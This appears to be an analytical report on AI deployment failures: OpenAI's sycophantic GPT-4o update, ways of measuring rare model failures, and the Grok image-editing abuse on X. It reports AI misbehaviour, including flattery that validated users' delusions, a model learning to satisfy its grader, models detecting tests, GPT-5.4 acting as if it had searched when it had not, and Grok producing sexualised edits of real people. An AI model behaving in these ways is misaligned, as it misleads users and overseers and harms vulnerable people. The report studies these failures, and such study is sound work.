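The two accounts differ on how specific this warning was. OpenAI wrote that some testers felt the model was "slightly" off and some were more worried about its tone and style, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both could be true if the discussion stayed outside the formal test results. But if the employees are right, OpenAI had a more specific warning than it described.

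### The decision to launch

OpenAI said it had to decide whether to hold back an update that had good evaluation and A/B test results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert ...". It launched the update, citing the positive signals from users, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

The A/B result was weak grounds for dismissing the testers' concern. It showed that people liked HH, but the testers doubted whether the model was behaving well, and people can like a model because it behaves badly. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, thought the biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the experts.

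The testers' doubts could not formally block the launch because OpenAI did not yet treat personality problems as a reason to stop a release. The figures favoring the update also mattered commercially. By April 2025, the share of users returning each day or week had become an important measure at OpenAI. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update, but neither account names the person who approved the launch. Georgetown Law asked the company who it was, among other questions.

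### From rollout to rollback

- **Thursday 24 April:** OpenAI began the rollout.
- **Friday 25 April:** It completed the rollout. Sam Altman announced on X that the update had improved "both intelligence and personality".
- **Saturday 26 and Sunday 27 April:** Staff monitored early use while users complained publicly about the flattery. By Sunday the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, staff changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the effect quickly.
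- **Monday 28 April:** OpenAI began a full rollback, which took around 24 hours because staff wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new faults.
- **Tuesday 29 April:** With the earlier version back in place, the company published its first, short explanation.

The version OpenAI restored, a late-March update known internally as GG, was also sycophantic, though less so than the one it withdrew. OpenAI described GG's behaviour as "more balanced", but Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company did not go back further because it wanted to keep GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

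Earlier signs had appeared in March, when Altman and other leaders received a burst of puzzling emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. At the time, OpenAI searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

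### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI's most important promise was to formally consider hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch. It would do so even when the only evidence was a rough proxy or testers' judgement, and even when the A/B results looked good. Under that rule, the testers' doubts about HH could have blocked its release.

OpenAI also promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give hands-on testing more weight, and improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests. In some cases, it planned an optional "alpha" phase in which volunteers would try a model and comment on it directly. It would announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations. In its first post, the company had promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction when collecting feedback and to let users choose among several personalities.

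These commitments leave OpenAI much discretion, because they don't specify a sycophancy score or a number of tester objections that would require it to stop a release. Georgetown Law noted in July 2025 that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone independent to verify them.

### Measuring sycophancy since

Experts quoted in Goldman's *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (2025) saw no easy fix. One, Stanford researcher Sanmi Koyejo, thought a full solution would require substantial changes to how companies develop and train models. OpenAI changed its training for GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that staff scored answers for sycophancy on conversations resembling real use, then used the score as a reward signal. On a fixed set of test messages, the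 main GPT-5 model scored 0.052, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). In early A/B tests on real traffic, the share of sycophantic answers fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users.

These are large improvements, and the result from real traffic is more convincing. But if the test grader resembles the one used in training, the model may partly have learned to satisfy the grader. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a post on the forum LessWrong, welcomes the reduction in obvious flattery but warns that training against it could eventually produce a subtler kind that users don't notice.

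OpenAI went on to test for related harms, introducing an evaluation of emotional reliance in October 2025. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports that work with more than 170 mental health experts had led to 65–80% fewer answers that fell short of the company's standards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a harder test, in which simulated users hold long conversations with the model and graders check every reply. Astra did better than its predecessor on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm.

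The company has also tried to find faults that nobody has written a test for. In a method called deployment simulation, staff take recent real conversations, remove the old model's last answer and have an unreleased model write a new one. They then search the new answers for bad behaviour and estimate how common it will be after launch. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that, in a study of GPT-5.4, the method correctly predicted whether a behaviour would become more or less common for 92% of behaviours whose rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5. The method might have revealed HH's flattery before launch. It is less suited to sycophancy that builds up over many exchanges, because the new model writes only the next answer in a conversation that an older model helped to shape.

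Anthropic measured sycophancy in real use of its chatbot, Claude, and reported the results in *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026). The sample was a million conversations from March and April 2026, about 38,000 of which sought personal guidance. An automated grader checked whether Claude pushed back, held its position when challenged, kept praise in proportion and spoke frankly. It found sycophancy in 9% of the guidance conversations, but 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The rate was 18% when users pushed back and 9% when they did not.

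Anthropic then trained new models on invented relationship problems that included this kind of pressure. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 when giving relationship guidance. The two models also differed in many other ways, so the company could not tell how much of the improvement came from the new training. The grader was itself a Claude model, though staff checked a small subset of its judgements by hand.

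A model's low score on one sycophancy test may be a poor guide to its score on another, because researchers use the word for several behaviours. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) compares three benchmarks. SycEval measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user disputes it. A test by Perez and colleagues measures how often a model agrees with a user's opinions on topics like politics and philosophy. ELEPHANT measures how often a model excessively protects a user's self-image. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues identified five ways of measuring sycophancy in the research they reviewed for *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025), and objected that none of that research checked whether people perceive the answers as sycophantic.

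### Haste or a failure of measurement?

Georgetown Law concluded that OpenAI had released the update too early. In the year before the release, the company had dissolved a team working on long-term safety, and nearly half of its researchers working on the safety of highly capable AI had reportedly left. In the months before the update, OpenAI launched two products before publishing their safety reports, and the Financial Times reported that it had sharply cut the time for testing.

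There is little evidence that OpenAI rushed this update, although this history makes it plausible. The reported cuts were mainly to tests for catastrophic risks, which would not have caught flattery. Neither OpenAI nor the employees interviewed by Hill and Valentino-DeVries described a shortened test or a fixed launch date, unlike employees who spoke about the original GPT-4o launch in May 2024.

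The good numbers are better explained by poor measurement. Another month of the same offline and safety evaluations would probably have produced the same results. OpenAI blamed its focus on short-term feedback, so a longer A/B test might have helped if users had grown tired of the flattery. But it might just as easily have shown more people returning every day.

With more time, OpenAI could have tested HH specifically for sycophancy, either by waiting for the evaluations it was already developing or by running the tests that Anthropic had made public. Anthropic's tests might not have been enough, though. Perez and colleagues' test measures agreement with a user's opinions, while HH's most obvious fault was extravagant praise and validation, which is closer to what ELEPHANT measures.

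Haste is a more plausible explanation for the decision to launch, since OpenAI admits that it overrode its testers' doubts. If release pressure contributed, it probably came from the value the company placed on user approval and return visits rather than from a deadline, though the evidence for this is circumstantial.

OpenAI noticed the fault within days and reversed it, which limited the harm and could be seen as evidence that the system worked. OpenAI argues that real use helps reveal subtle problems that tests miss. Willison compared its account to a good engineering report on a service outage, and many companies would have explained less. But this fault was unusually easy to notice, and by then the update had gone out across a service with 500 million weekly users. The less obvious sycophancy in GG remained after the rollback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people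 who had mental health crises while talking with ChatGPT, including nine who went to hospital and three who died. HH was in use for only a few days, so it cannot account for all of these cases, and they do not prove that sycophancy caused the crises. But they suggest that a fast rollback does little to protect against harms that public complaints don't reveal.

User approval and safety came into conflict again that autumn. Some users found GPT-5 cold and felt they had lost a friend. In October 2025, according to four employees, Turley told staff that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

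## How many users turn rare failures into many cases

Meeting OpenAI's goal of 5% more daily users would have exposed about 5% more people each day to any fault in ChatGPT. The number of users is one of five factors that determine how many cases a fault produces.

### The exposure formula

The expected number of cases is

N × u × r × p × T

where N is the number of users, u is how many times each of them uses the product per week, r is the share of those uses that are risky, p is the failure rate in risky uses, and T is the number of weeks the fault is live. A use is risky if the fault could show up in it. If the fault is in how a chatbot responds to people in crisis, a request for a recipe isn't risky.

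Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot has 500 million users who each have ten conversations a week. One conversation in 1,000 involves someone in crisis, and the chatbot handles 1% of those badly. That makes 50,000 bad conversations a week, or 100,000 if the company takes two weeks to fix the fault. But only one conversation in 100,000 is affected, so a reviewer who read a few thousand at random would probably see nothing wrong.

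A company has the most control over N at launch, when it can open a product to a few thousand people or to everyone. Later, N depends mainly on demand, and a company competing for customers wants it to grow. Users decide how often they come back, but reminders, memory and an agreeable personality encourage them to return. The flattering GPT-4o update probably raised both u and p, since it brought people back more often and gave them worse answers.

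The value of r depends mostly on what people ask, though a company can influence it through advertising and by choosing whom to admit. For example, OpenAI predicts from users' behaviour whether they are under 18 and moves likely minors to a version of ChatGPT for teenagers, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026). Training and filters lower p. Monitoring and a quick rollback shorten T, which has no fixed end for an open-weight model.

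Halving any one factor halves the number of cases, so a company that is unsure of p just before a launch can still limit the damage by starting with fewer users or preparing to withdraw the product quickly.

It matters that r is a share of uses, not users. If 1% of users are in crisis and they talk to the chatbot five times as often as everyone else, they account for almost 5% of its conversations. An estimate based on the share of users would miss about four fifths of the risk.

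### Why tests miss rare faults

Suppose that a company runs n independent tests that resemble real use, and that the product fails in a share p of such uses. Each test passes with probability 1 − p, and all of them pass with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a fault appears once in a million uses, 10,000 tests have about a 1% chance of revealing it. A billion uses after launch would produce about 1,000 cases.

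A system can pass every test by chance even if its failure rate is above zero. The rule of three estimates how high that rate could plausibly be. If n tests produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/n. This bound is the failure rate p at which n tests would have only a 5% chance of producing no failures, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

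| Tests | Chance of catching a one-in-a-million fault | Upper bound on failure rate if all tests pass | Cases per billion uses at that bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 3,000,000 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.03% | 300,000 |
| 100,000 | 10% | 0.003% | 30,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 0.0003% | 3,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 95% | 0.0001% | 1,000 |

The last column gives an upper limit, and the true number could be zero. But a company that has run 10,000 tests without a failure has no statistical grounds for promising fewer than 300,000 failures in its first billion uses. To promise fewer, it needs other reasons, such as knowing how a filter works.

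This limits what a slower launch can achieve by itself. A team that runs 10,000 random tests a week has a 1% chance of catching the one-in-a-million fault in one week. With six months, which OpenAI's testers reportedly had for GPT-4, the chance would rise to 23%, so the team would probably still miss the fault. Extra time helps more if the team uses it to look where failures are likely.

### When tests do not resemble real use

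The upper bound applies only to the kind of use that the tests imitate. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) showed how narrow that kind of use can be. The researchers gave five open-weight models 313 harmful requests, such as how to write an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details, without trying to get round the models' safeguards. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, using the most likely words, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When it gave 10,000 varied answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five on both measures, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

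The wording of a request mattered even more. Angell and colleagues used another model to rephrase 309 of the requests in 25 ordinary ways each. One request asked how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender. They estimated that the model Phi-4 would answer it harmfully about five times in a trillion. For the worst rephrasing, which asked for ways to "belittle" someone, the estimate was 1.5 times in a thousand. Developers could have tested the original wording a million times without a harmful answer and still learned almost nothing about the risk from the rephrased request.

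Tests that repeat the same few prompts are not independent, so running 100 prompts 100 times each gives much less evidence than running 10,000 different ones. Graders also miss failures. If a grader notices only half of them, a clean result on n tests puts the upper bound on the failure rate at 6/n instead of 3/n. And a test that checks a single answer cannot detect a fault that develops over months of conversation, as Adam Raine's parents allege happened in their son's conversations.

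A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI researchers asked GPT-5.2 to sort its own transcripts into tests and real use. It labelled as tests at least 98.9% of conventional tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. Many of the cues were obvious, such as exam-style questions. If a model behaves better when it detects signs of a test, its failure rate will be lower in tests than in real use, and running more of the same tests will make the company more confident in an inaccurate rate.

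Tests can also overestimate how often a model will fail. Red teamers choose prompts that are likely to cause failures, so a model's failure rate on their prompts is usually far higher than in ordinary use. Although these tests are good for finding faults, they are a poor way to predict how many users will encounter them.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

One way to deal with the shortage of tests is to get more information from each. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) did this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* by measuring a query's elicitation probability, the chance that a model's answer to it will show the unwanted behaviour. Two queries that both seem harmless after one answer may have elicitation probabilities of one in 10,000 and one in 100. Much of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, and a larger set of queries will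 usually contain some with even higher ones.

Jones and colleagues found that the highest elicitation probability rises in a regular way as the number of queries grows. Each tenfold increase in queries multiplies the negative logarithm of that probability by a roughly constant factor. For example, if the worst of 100 queries has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the worst of 1,000 has 1 in 1,000, the negative base-10 logarithms are 4 and 3, so the factor is 3/4. The next two values are 2.25 and about 1.7, so the worst of 10,000 queries should have a probability of about 1 in 180, and the worst of 100,000 about 1 in 50. In practice, they fitted the trend to the ten highest values in the test set.

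The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 machine-written queries for each. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the sample sizes they tried, forecasts were that close 72% of the time. The method underestimated the probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. An underestimate could persuade a company to launch.

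A tenfold margin of error is wide, but 900 clean tests alone would leave much more uncertainty. A forecast with that margin may be enough to show that a launch needs another safeguard, though not to predict how many people will be affected. The largest forecasts covered only about a thousand times as many queries as the test set, whereas products handle billions of queries a day. The researchers also assumed that queries after launch would come from the same mix as those in the test, which will not hold when people looking for weaknesses change their approach.

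Measuring an elicitation probability can take thousands of answers. Angell and colleagues reduced that number with importance sampling, a standard method for studying rare events. They altered a model's internal signals to make harmful answers more common, collected answers from the altered version, and weighted each one to correct for the change. If the altered model is 100 times as likely as the original to produce a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as one hundredth of a case. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. Ordinary sampling would have a 5% chance of seeing such an event even once in 500 tries. The method requires access to a model's parameters, so outsiders cannot use it on closed models. The experiments also covered only single answers from models that do not reason step by step before replying.

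Other researchers are trying to do without that access. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models (2026)* presents a way to estimate how often a model will use extreme amounts of computing resources, and reports results for ten open-weight and two leading models. It is still difficult to generate realistic examples of a rare behaviour for staff to study before launch. *PosteriorBench (2026)* compared methods for doing this on behaviours simple enough to define as a text pattern, such as profanity or a sudden switch of language. None of the methods was both efficient and faithful to how the behaviour really occurs.

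OpenAI's deployment simulation, in which an unreleased model answers recent real conversations, avoids much of the mismatch between tests and use. The company's researchers checked it on about 1.3 million conversations from four models in the GPT-5 series. Most predicted rates were within a factor of two to five of the rates after launch. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations and later found 35.2, a 21-fold error that they attribute mainly to differences between the simulated and real software. Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, their forecasts were no better on average than assuming the previous model's rates would continue, though they were usually better where the rate changed substantially.

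OpenAI says the method cannot be expected to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. If users send two billion messages a day, a behaviour at that limit would occur 10,000 times a day. The researchers also left out business customers and traffic from other companies' products, where the same model may receive quite different requests.

### What OpenAI's mental health figures count

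In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations (2025)*, published on 27 October, OpenAI estimated what percentages of its weekly users show signs of serious distress. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* converted two of the percentages into numbers of people, and the same calculation gives the third number. The last column below applies the 2025 percentages to the 1.2 billion weekly users that OpenAI reported in December 2026.

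| Signs in a given week | Share of users | At 800 million users | At 1.2 billion users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 840,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |

The last column is only a rough guide, because new users may differ from earlier ones and OpenAI warned that its estimates could change materially. The 2025 percentages appear to be the latest it has published. On 30 October 2026 the company promised a Community Safety Report, with the first due in early 2027. Sina's *OpenAI将于2027年初发布首份安全报告* (2026) reports that it will cover the second half of 2026, including violence prevention and how well OpenAI's safeguards work. Constantin reported that the October announcement also disclosed more than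 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter, a new count. That number depends on OpenAI's rules for when to contact the police as well as on how many users are dangerous.

The figures in the table are uncertain because detecting rare events produces many false alarms. Suppose 0.1% of users show some sign of distress, and a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It will flag about 0.19% of users, and more than half of those flags will be mistakes. OpenAI acknowledges this and says it tolerates some false positives to miss fewer real cases. The rows cannot be added together, because some users appear in more than one category. Multiplying the weekly figures by 52 would overstate the yearly total, because many of the same people will appear week after week.

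The 1.2 million people include those whom ChatGPT answered well and directed to a crisis line, so even a perfect count of people in distress would not show how many it failed. Calculating that number requires the share of these conversations in which ChatGPT gave a bad answer, but OpenAI published only the change in that share. It estimated that its October 2025 update had cut unsatisfactory answers about suicide and self-harm by 65% in real use. If ChatGPT had been mishandling the conversations of 1% of the 1.2 million, the update would have reduced the number of people affected from 12,000 a week to 4,200. If it had been mishandling those of 0.1%, the number would have fallen from 1,200 to 420.

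OpenAI also reported that the updated model gave satisfactory answers in 91% of more than 1,000 test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI chose those conversations for their high chance of producing a bad answer, and it states that the error rates do not represent average use. Multiplying the remaining 9% by 1.2 million therefore would not show how many people ChatGPT fails each week. There is also some disagreement about what counts as a bad answer, since clinicians who rated the same answers agreed with each other 71–77% of the time.

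Outside tests have also found failures in ChatGPT. Common Sense Media, a child safety group, found that ChatGPT for Teens failed in five key areas (Bonifacic, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, 2026). The same month, the Los Angeles Times covered a report that safeguards meant to alert parents to a suicidal teenager had failed (Chakarian, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*, 2026). Such tests can prove that a safety gap exists, but they do not measure how often teenagers encounter it.

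Establishing harm takes a further step, because a person may ignore a bad answer or come to harm despite a good one. Researchers would have to estimate what would have happened to the same people without ChatGPT. The New York Times found nearly 50 crises, but these are too few, and were not collected systematically enough, to support such an estimate. Several US states were investigating possible harm to users by June 2026, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026), but an investigation does not establish that harm occurred.

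One strong reply to the large numbers is that any group of 800 million people includes many who are ill or suicidal. Suppose that 1% of people plan suicide in a given year, and that the danger lasts eight weeks on average. About 0.15% of the population would then be in danger in any given week, which is the same as OpenAI's figure. The 1% and the eight weeks are invented, and a proper comparison would need rates for the same symptoms, period and countries. eMarketer's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says* reports that 23.4% of US adults had a mental illness in the past year, but that figure is unsuitable because it covers every kind of mental illness over a whole year.

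If the rates match, that would be some evidence that ChatGPT isn't making distress more common among its users, but it wouldn't show that ChatGPT treats distressed people well. In the exposure formula, the population rate affects r, the share of uses that are risky, but the failure rate p remains unknown. A company that knows more than a million people in danger will use its product every week has good reason to measure p before a launch.

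### Why scale is more than multiplication

The formula gives an average, which can hide how much the number of cases varies. For example, a million people might get advice from 10,000 independent clinics with 100 patients each, or from a single chatbot. If each clinic has a 1% chance of adopting a harmful practice, and the chatbot has a 1% chance of learning it in training, the expected number of people exposed is 10,000 either way. The actual number will usually be between 8,000 and 12,000 with the clinics, but with the chatbot there is a 99% chance that it will be zero and a 1% chance that it will be a million.

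In a correlated failure, many cases happen together because they share a cause. This risk makes a good safety record less reassuring, since a chatbot company could launch dozens of safe updates before one that goes wrong for everybody. Correlated failures can also overwhelm services like crisis lines, which plan for a fairly steady number of calls. When every user has the same version, there is no unaffected group to compare them with, so a gradual change in people's behaviour is harder to trace to the product.

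Users also copy each other. When someone finds a prompt that gets round a safeguard and posts it online, other people try it, as happened with Grok's image editing. Then r is no longer constant, and time matters much more than in the simple formula. If a fault causes 10 cases on the first day and the number of new cases doubles daily, it will have caused 310 cases after five days and 10,230 after ten. Fixing it in five days instead of ten would prevent 97% of the cases, compared with half if the daily number stayed constant.

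Other products can also inherit a fault. Many companies build services on a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, adding a standing instruction that tells it to act as, say, a sales or medical assistant. Jones and colleagues gave one Claude model 100,000 different instructions of this kind and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Some instructions made the bad choice much more likely than others did, so a model that behaves well in its developer's own chatbot may behave badly in another company's product. The developer may not see the failure, and its rollback may not reach customers who have chosen to stay on a particular version. A proper estimate of N would include the users of all these products.

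### Does scale also speed up repair?

A fault that occurs once in a million uses might take years to appear in a small product, but it will appear within minutes in a product with a billion uses a day. Suppose a company notices a fault like this at the 100th case and then needs two days to fix it. With a million uses a day, the company notices after 100 days, and the fault causes about 102 cases in all. With a billion uses a day, it notices within two and a half hours, but another 2,000 cases occur before the fix. A thousand times as much use therefore leads to about 21 times as many cases, so harm does not necessarily grow in proportion to the number of users. This is also why a staged release can help, since it lets a company find the fault while few people are exposed.

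Fixes can spread as widely as failures. OpenAI's October 2025 update went into ChatGPT's default model, so the estimated 65% fall in bad answers about suicide applied across a service with 800 million users. Training human counsellors could not have changed as many conversations that quickly.

But all this depends on somebody recognising the 100th case. ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025 drew jokes and public complaints within a weekend. A person whose delusion ChatGPT encourages may be grateful, and no one else may see the conversation. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing content among millions of messages. More users produce more evidence of a fault, but also more material to search. If the company does not find the fault, the number of cases grows in proportion to use.

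## Grok's image editing: a feature launched without adequate safeguards

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began telling Grok to alter photographs of real women and children so that they appeared in revealing clothing or sexual poses. The chatbot posted many of the altered pictures publicly, so anyone on X could see the problem. Elon Musk controls both X and Grok's developer, xAI. The two companies say they learned of the abuse on 28 December, but they did not restrict the tool until 8 January. By one estimate, Grok posted about three million sexualised images over those eleven days.

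### How the feature reached X

People can use Grok in a private chat on X, on its own website and app, or by tagging the @Grok account in a public thread. The fullest official history is in *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's report on its investigation under Canadian privacy law. xAI let the @Grok account generate images in March 2025 and edit them about a month later. In July it introduced a new model, Grok Imagine, which was better at preserving a person's face. On 23 and 24 December it added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including other people's. The button took users to Grok's website, where they could change the picture and download it or post it on X.

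PetaPixel's *X Users Have the Power to Edit Any Image Without Permission* (2025) reproduces a complaint from 24 December and a post from 25 December in which Musk promoted the tool, although some news reports date the launch to 29 December.

Most of the reported abuse went through the @Grok account, not the button. The account had already been able to edit photographs for about eight months, so the button cannot fully explain the surge, though it may have made more people aware of what Grok could do.

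### A design that multiplied the harm

Anyone with an X account could edit images for free. Before the January restrictions, verified users, who mostly pay for their accounts, made only 22% of the images, according to *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) by AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates algorithms. Up to 78% therefore came from people using Grok for free.

PetaPixel reported that Grok's image editing feature was on by default, that nobody could opt out, and that X did not notify people when someone edited their pictures. Users could edit old family photographs as well as new posts. In *Grok Unleashed*, the first AI Forensics report on the subject, Bouchaud (2026) found that 95% of a sample of 50,000 posts mentioning @Grok were replies, nearly all to somebody else's post. The sample includes ordinary questions to the chatbot, but at least a quarter of the posts asked for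 an image.

@Grok then published the result in the same thread, where the victim, her followers and strangers could see it. An ordinary chatbot shows a picture only to the user who asked for it. Other users could also see that such requests worked, and the Guardian reported that users coached one another on how to word them.

On 31 December Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times analysis (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), found that Grok's account posted 311,762 images in the nine days before this and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after, a 14-fold increase. Some of the increase would probably have happened anyway, because the trend was already spreading. The detection company Copyleaks thought the trend may have begun with adult-content creators who asked Grok for sexualised pictures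 of themselves as marketing. Still, users have little reason to think a use of the service is forbidden when its owner treats that use as a joke.

Websites for making fake sexual images existed long before Grok's image editing feature, but they were far smaller. One of the largest forums, Mr. Deepfakes, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.

### Three estimates

Three groups counted the images that @Grok posted. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, drew a random sample from eleven days of posts. The New York Times analysed a much larger set from one week, and AI Forensics looked at an earlier period.

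| | Center for Countering Digital Hate | New York Times | AI Forensics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 29 December to 8 January | 31 December to 8 January | 25 December to 1 January |
| Images examined | 20,000 of 4.6 million | 525,000, from 1 to 7 January | 20,000 |
| Method | AI-assisted classification | Two AI models, with some results checked by hand | AI model, with 100 images checked by hand |
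| What counted | Sexualised images of anyone | Sexualised images of women | People in minimal attire |
| Share | 65% | At least 41% | 53% |
| Estimated total | 3.0 million | At least 1.8 million | None given |

The Center's total is larger than the Times's mainly because it includes men and children. The three estimates for women alone are close. The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* reports that almost two million of the Center's three million images showed women, or about 43% of everything Grok posted in the period. In the AI Forensics sample, 81% of the images with people in minimal attire showed women, and these made up 43% of the whole sample. The Times's estimate, which was deliberately conservative, was 41%. This agreement is reassuring because the groups used different tools and somewhat different definitions.

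The Center's definition of "sexualised", however, would include an ordinary beach photograph. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, it covered sexual poses and situations, as well as any photorealistic picture of a person in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing.

None of these figures measures consent. The Center did not look at users' requests or the original photographs, so it could not tell how many of the images were edits of real pictures, whether the originals were already sexualised, or whether the people shown had agreed. "Three million non-consensual deepfakes" is therefore a misreading. (A deepfake is a realistic fake picture, video or recording, usually of a real person.) A doctoral researcher at Trinity College Dublin did look at requests, in a sample of about 500 posts, and the Guardian reported that nearly three quarters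 of them sought non-consensual images of real women or minors with clothing removed or added. This suggests that lack of consent was common, but the sample is too small and specific to estimate the number of victims from the three million images.

### How many images of children?

The Center's best-known figure, about 23,000 sexualised images of children, comes from 101 images in its sample, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* shows. Each sampled image stands for about 231 posted ones, so a few more or fewer in the sample would change the total noticeably. The share in the sample is

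p = 101 / 20,000 = 0.505%

and its standard error is

√(p(1 − p) / 20,000) ≈ 0.050 percentage points

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from 0.407% to 0.603%, or roughly 19,000 to 28,000 of the 4.62 million images. The same calculation for all sexualised images gives three million plus or minus about 31,000, so sampling error hardly affects the larger figure.

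The range does not allow for mistakes about age. If 20 of the 101 images showed young adults, the central estimate would fall to about 19,000, and it would rise if the classification had missed some children. The choice of definition affects the estimate even more. In the AI Forensics sample, 2% of the images, or about 400, showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger, whatever they were wearing. Bouchaud checked that group by hand and found 30 images of girls or young women in minimal attire. That is 0.15% of the sample, less than a third of the Center's rate, and would correspond to about 7,000 images out of 4.62 million. The earlier dates and narrower category may explain the difference, but both estimates put the number of such images Grok posted in the thousands.

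Not all of the images would necessarily meet a legal definition of child sexual abuse material. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes of "at least" 23,000 images of such material, which overstates the Center's finding by treating the figure as a minimum and by assuming that every image meets the definition.

All these figures are too low in another way, because they leave out images people made privately on Grok's website and app. xAI told the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that it had no reliable way to count harmful images there.

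### Warnings before the launch

xAI's AI safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, two people told the Washington Post (Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, in *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*). OpenAI and other rivals had dozens on similar teams. The xAI team was responsible for preventing major harms, such as users building cyberweapons, so its size is only an indirect measure of how much work went into image safeguards. Three senior employees responsible for product safety, AI safety and model behaviour announced in early December that they were leaving.

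Safety staff at X repeatedly warned management that the AI tools could let users make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities, according to Siddiqui and colleagues. Some of them found it hard to work out which team at xAI to contact. The staff also lacked a suitable filter, because X typically found child abuse images by matching them against a database of known ones, and a newly edited picture has no match.

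One person who worked with Grok's image generator had often seen requests to undress someone since the spring, and estimated that Grok complied about 90% of the time. The Post did not name the people who gave these accounts, but there was also public evidence. In June 2025, six months before the surge, a post on X about Grok's responses to such requests drew more than 27 million views.

The companies' own paperwork is stronger evidence because it does not depend on anyone's memory or motives. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada examined their privacy impact assessments, which evaluate how a product could affect people's personal information. X had assessed the image model that Grok used before July 2025, but it did not add Grok Imagine until March 2026. xAI had assessed Grok in general but left out the @Grok account because it considered the account just another way to reach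 existing services. xAI overlooked that the account publishes what it makes, which is its most dangerous property. xAI foresaw that individuals might use Grok for sexual exploitation or blackmail, but it rated the periodic generation of sexualised deepfakes as a "low" risk and did not consider that many users might do it.

European law also requires X to assess the risks of its platform each year. Vergnolle found that none of X's three reports assessed Grok.

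### Eleven days

X began what it called its crisis protocol on 28 December, and the two companies started searching for images that broke their rules. The @Grok account apologised that day for an image of two young girls, but the chatbot writes that account's posts, so the apology was not really a company statement. X's first official response came on 3 January. It blamed users, threatened them with suspension and announced no change to Grok, according to Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026).

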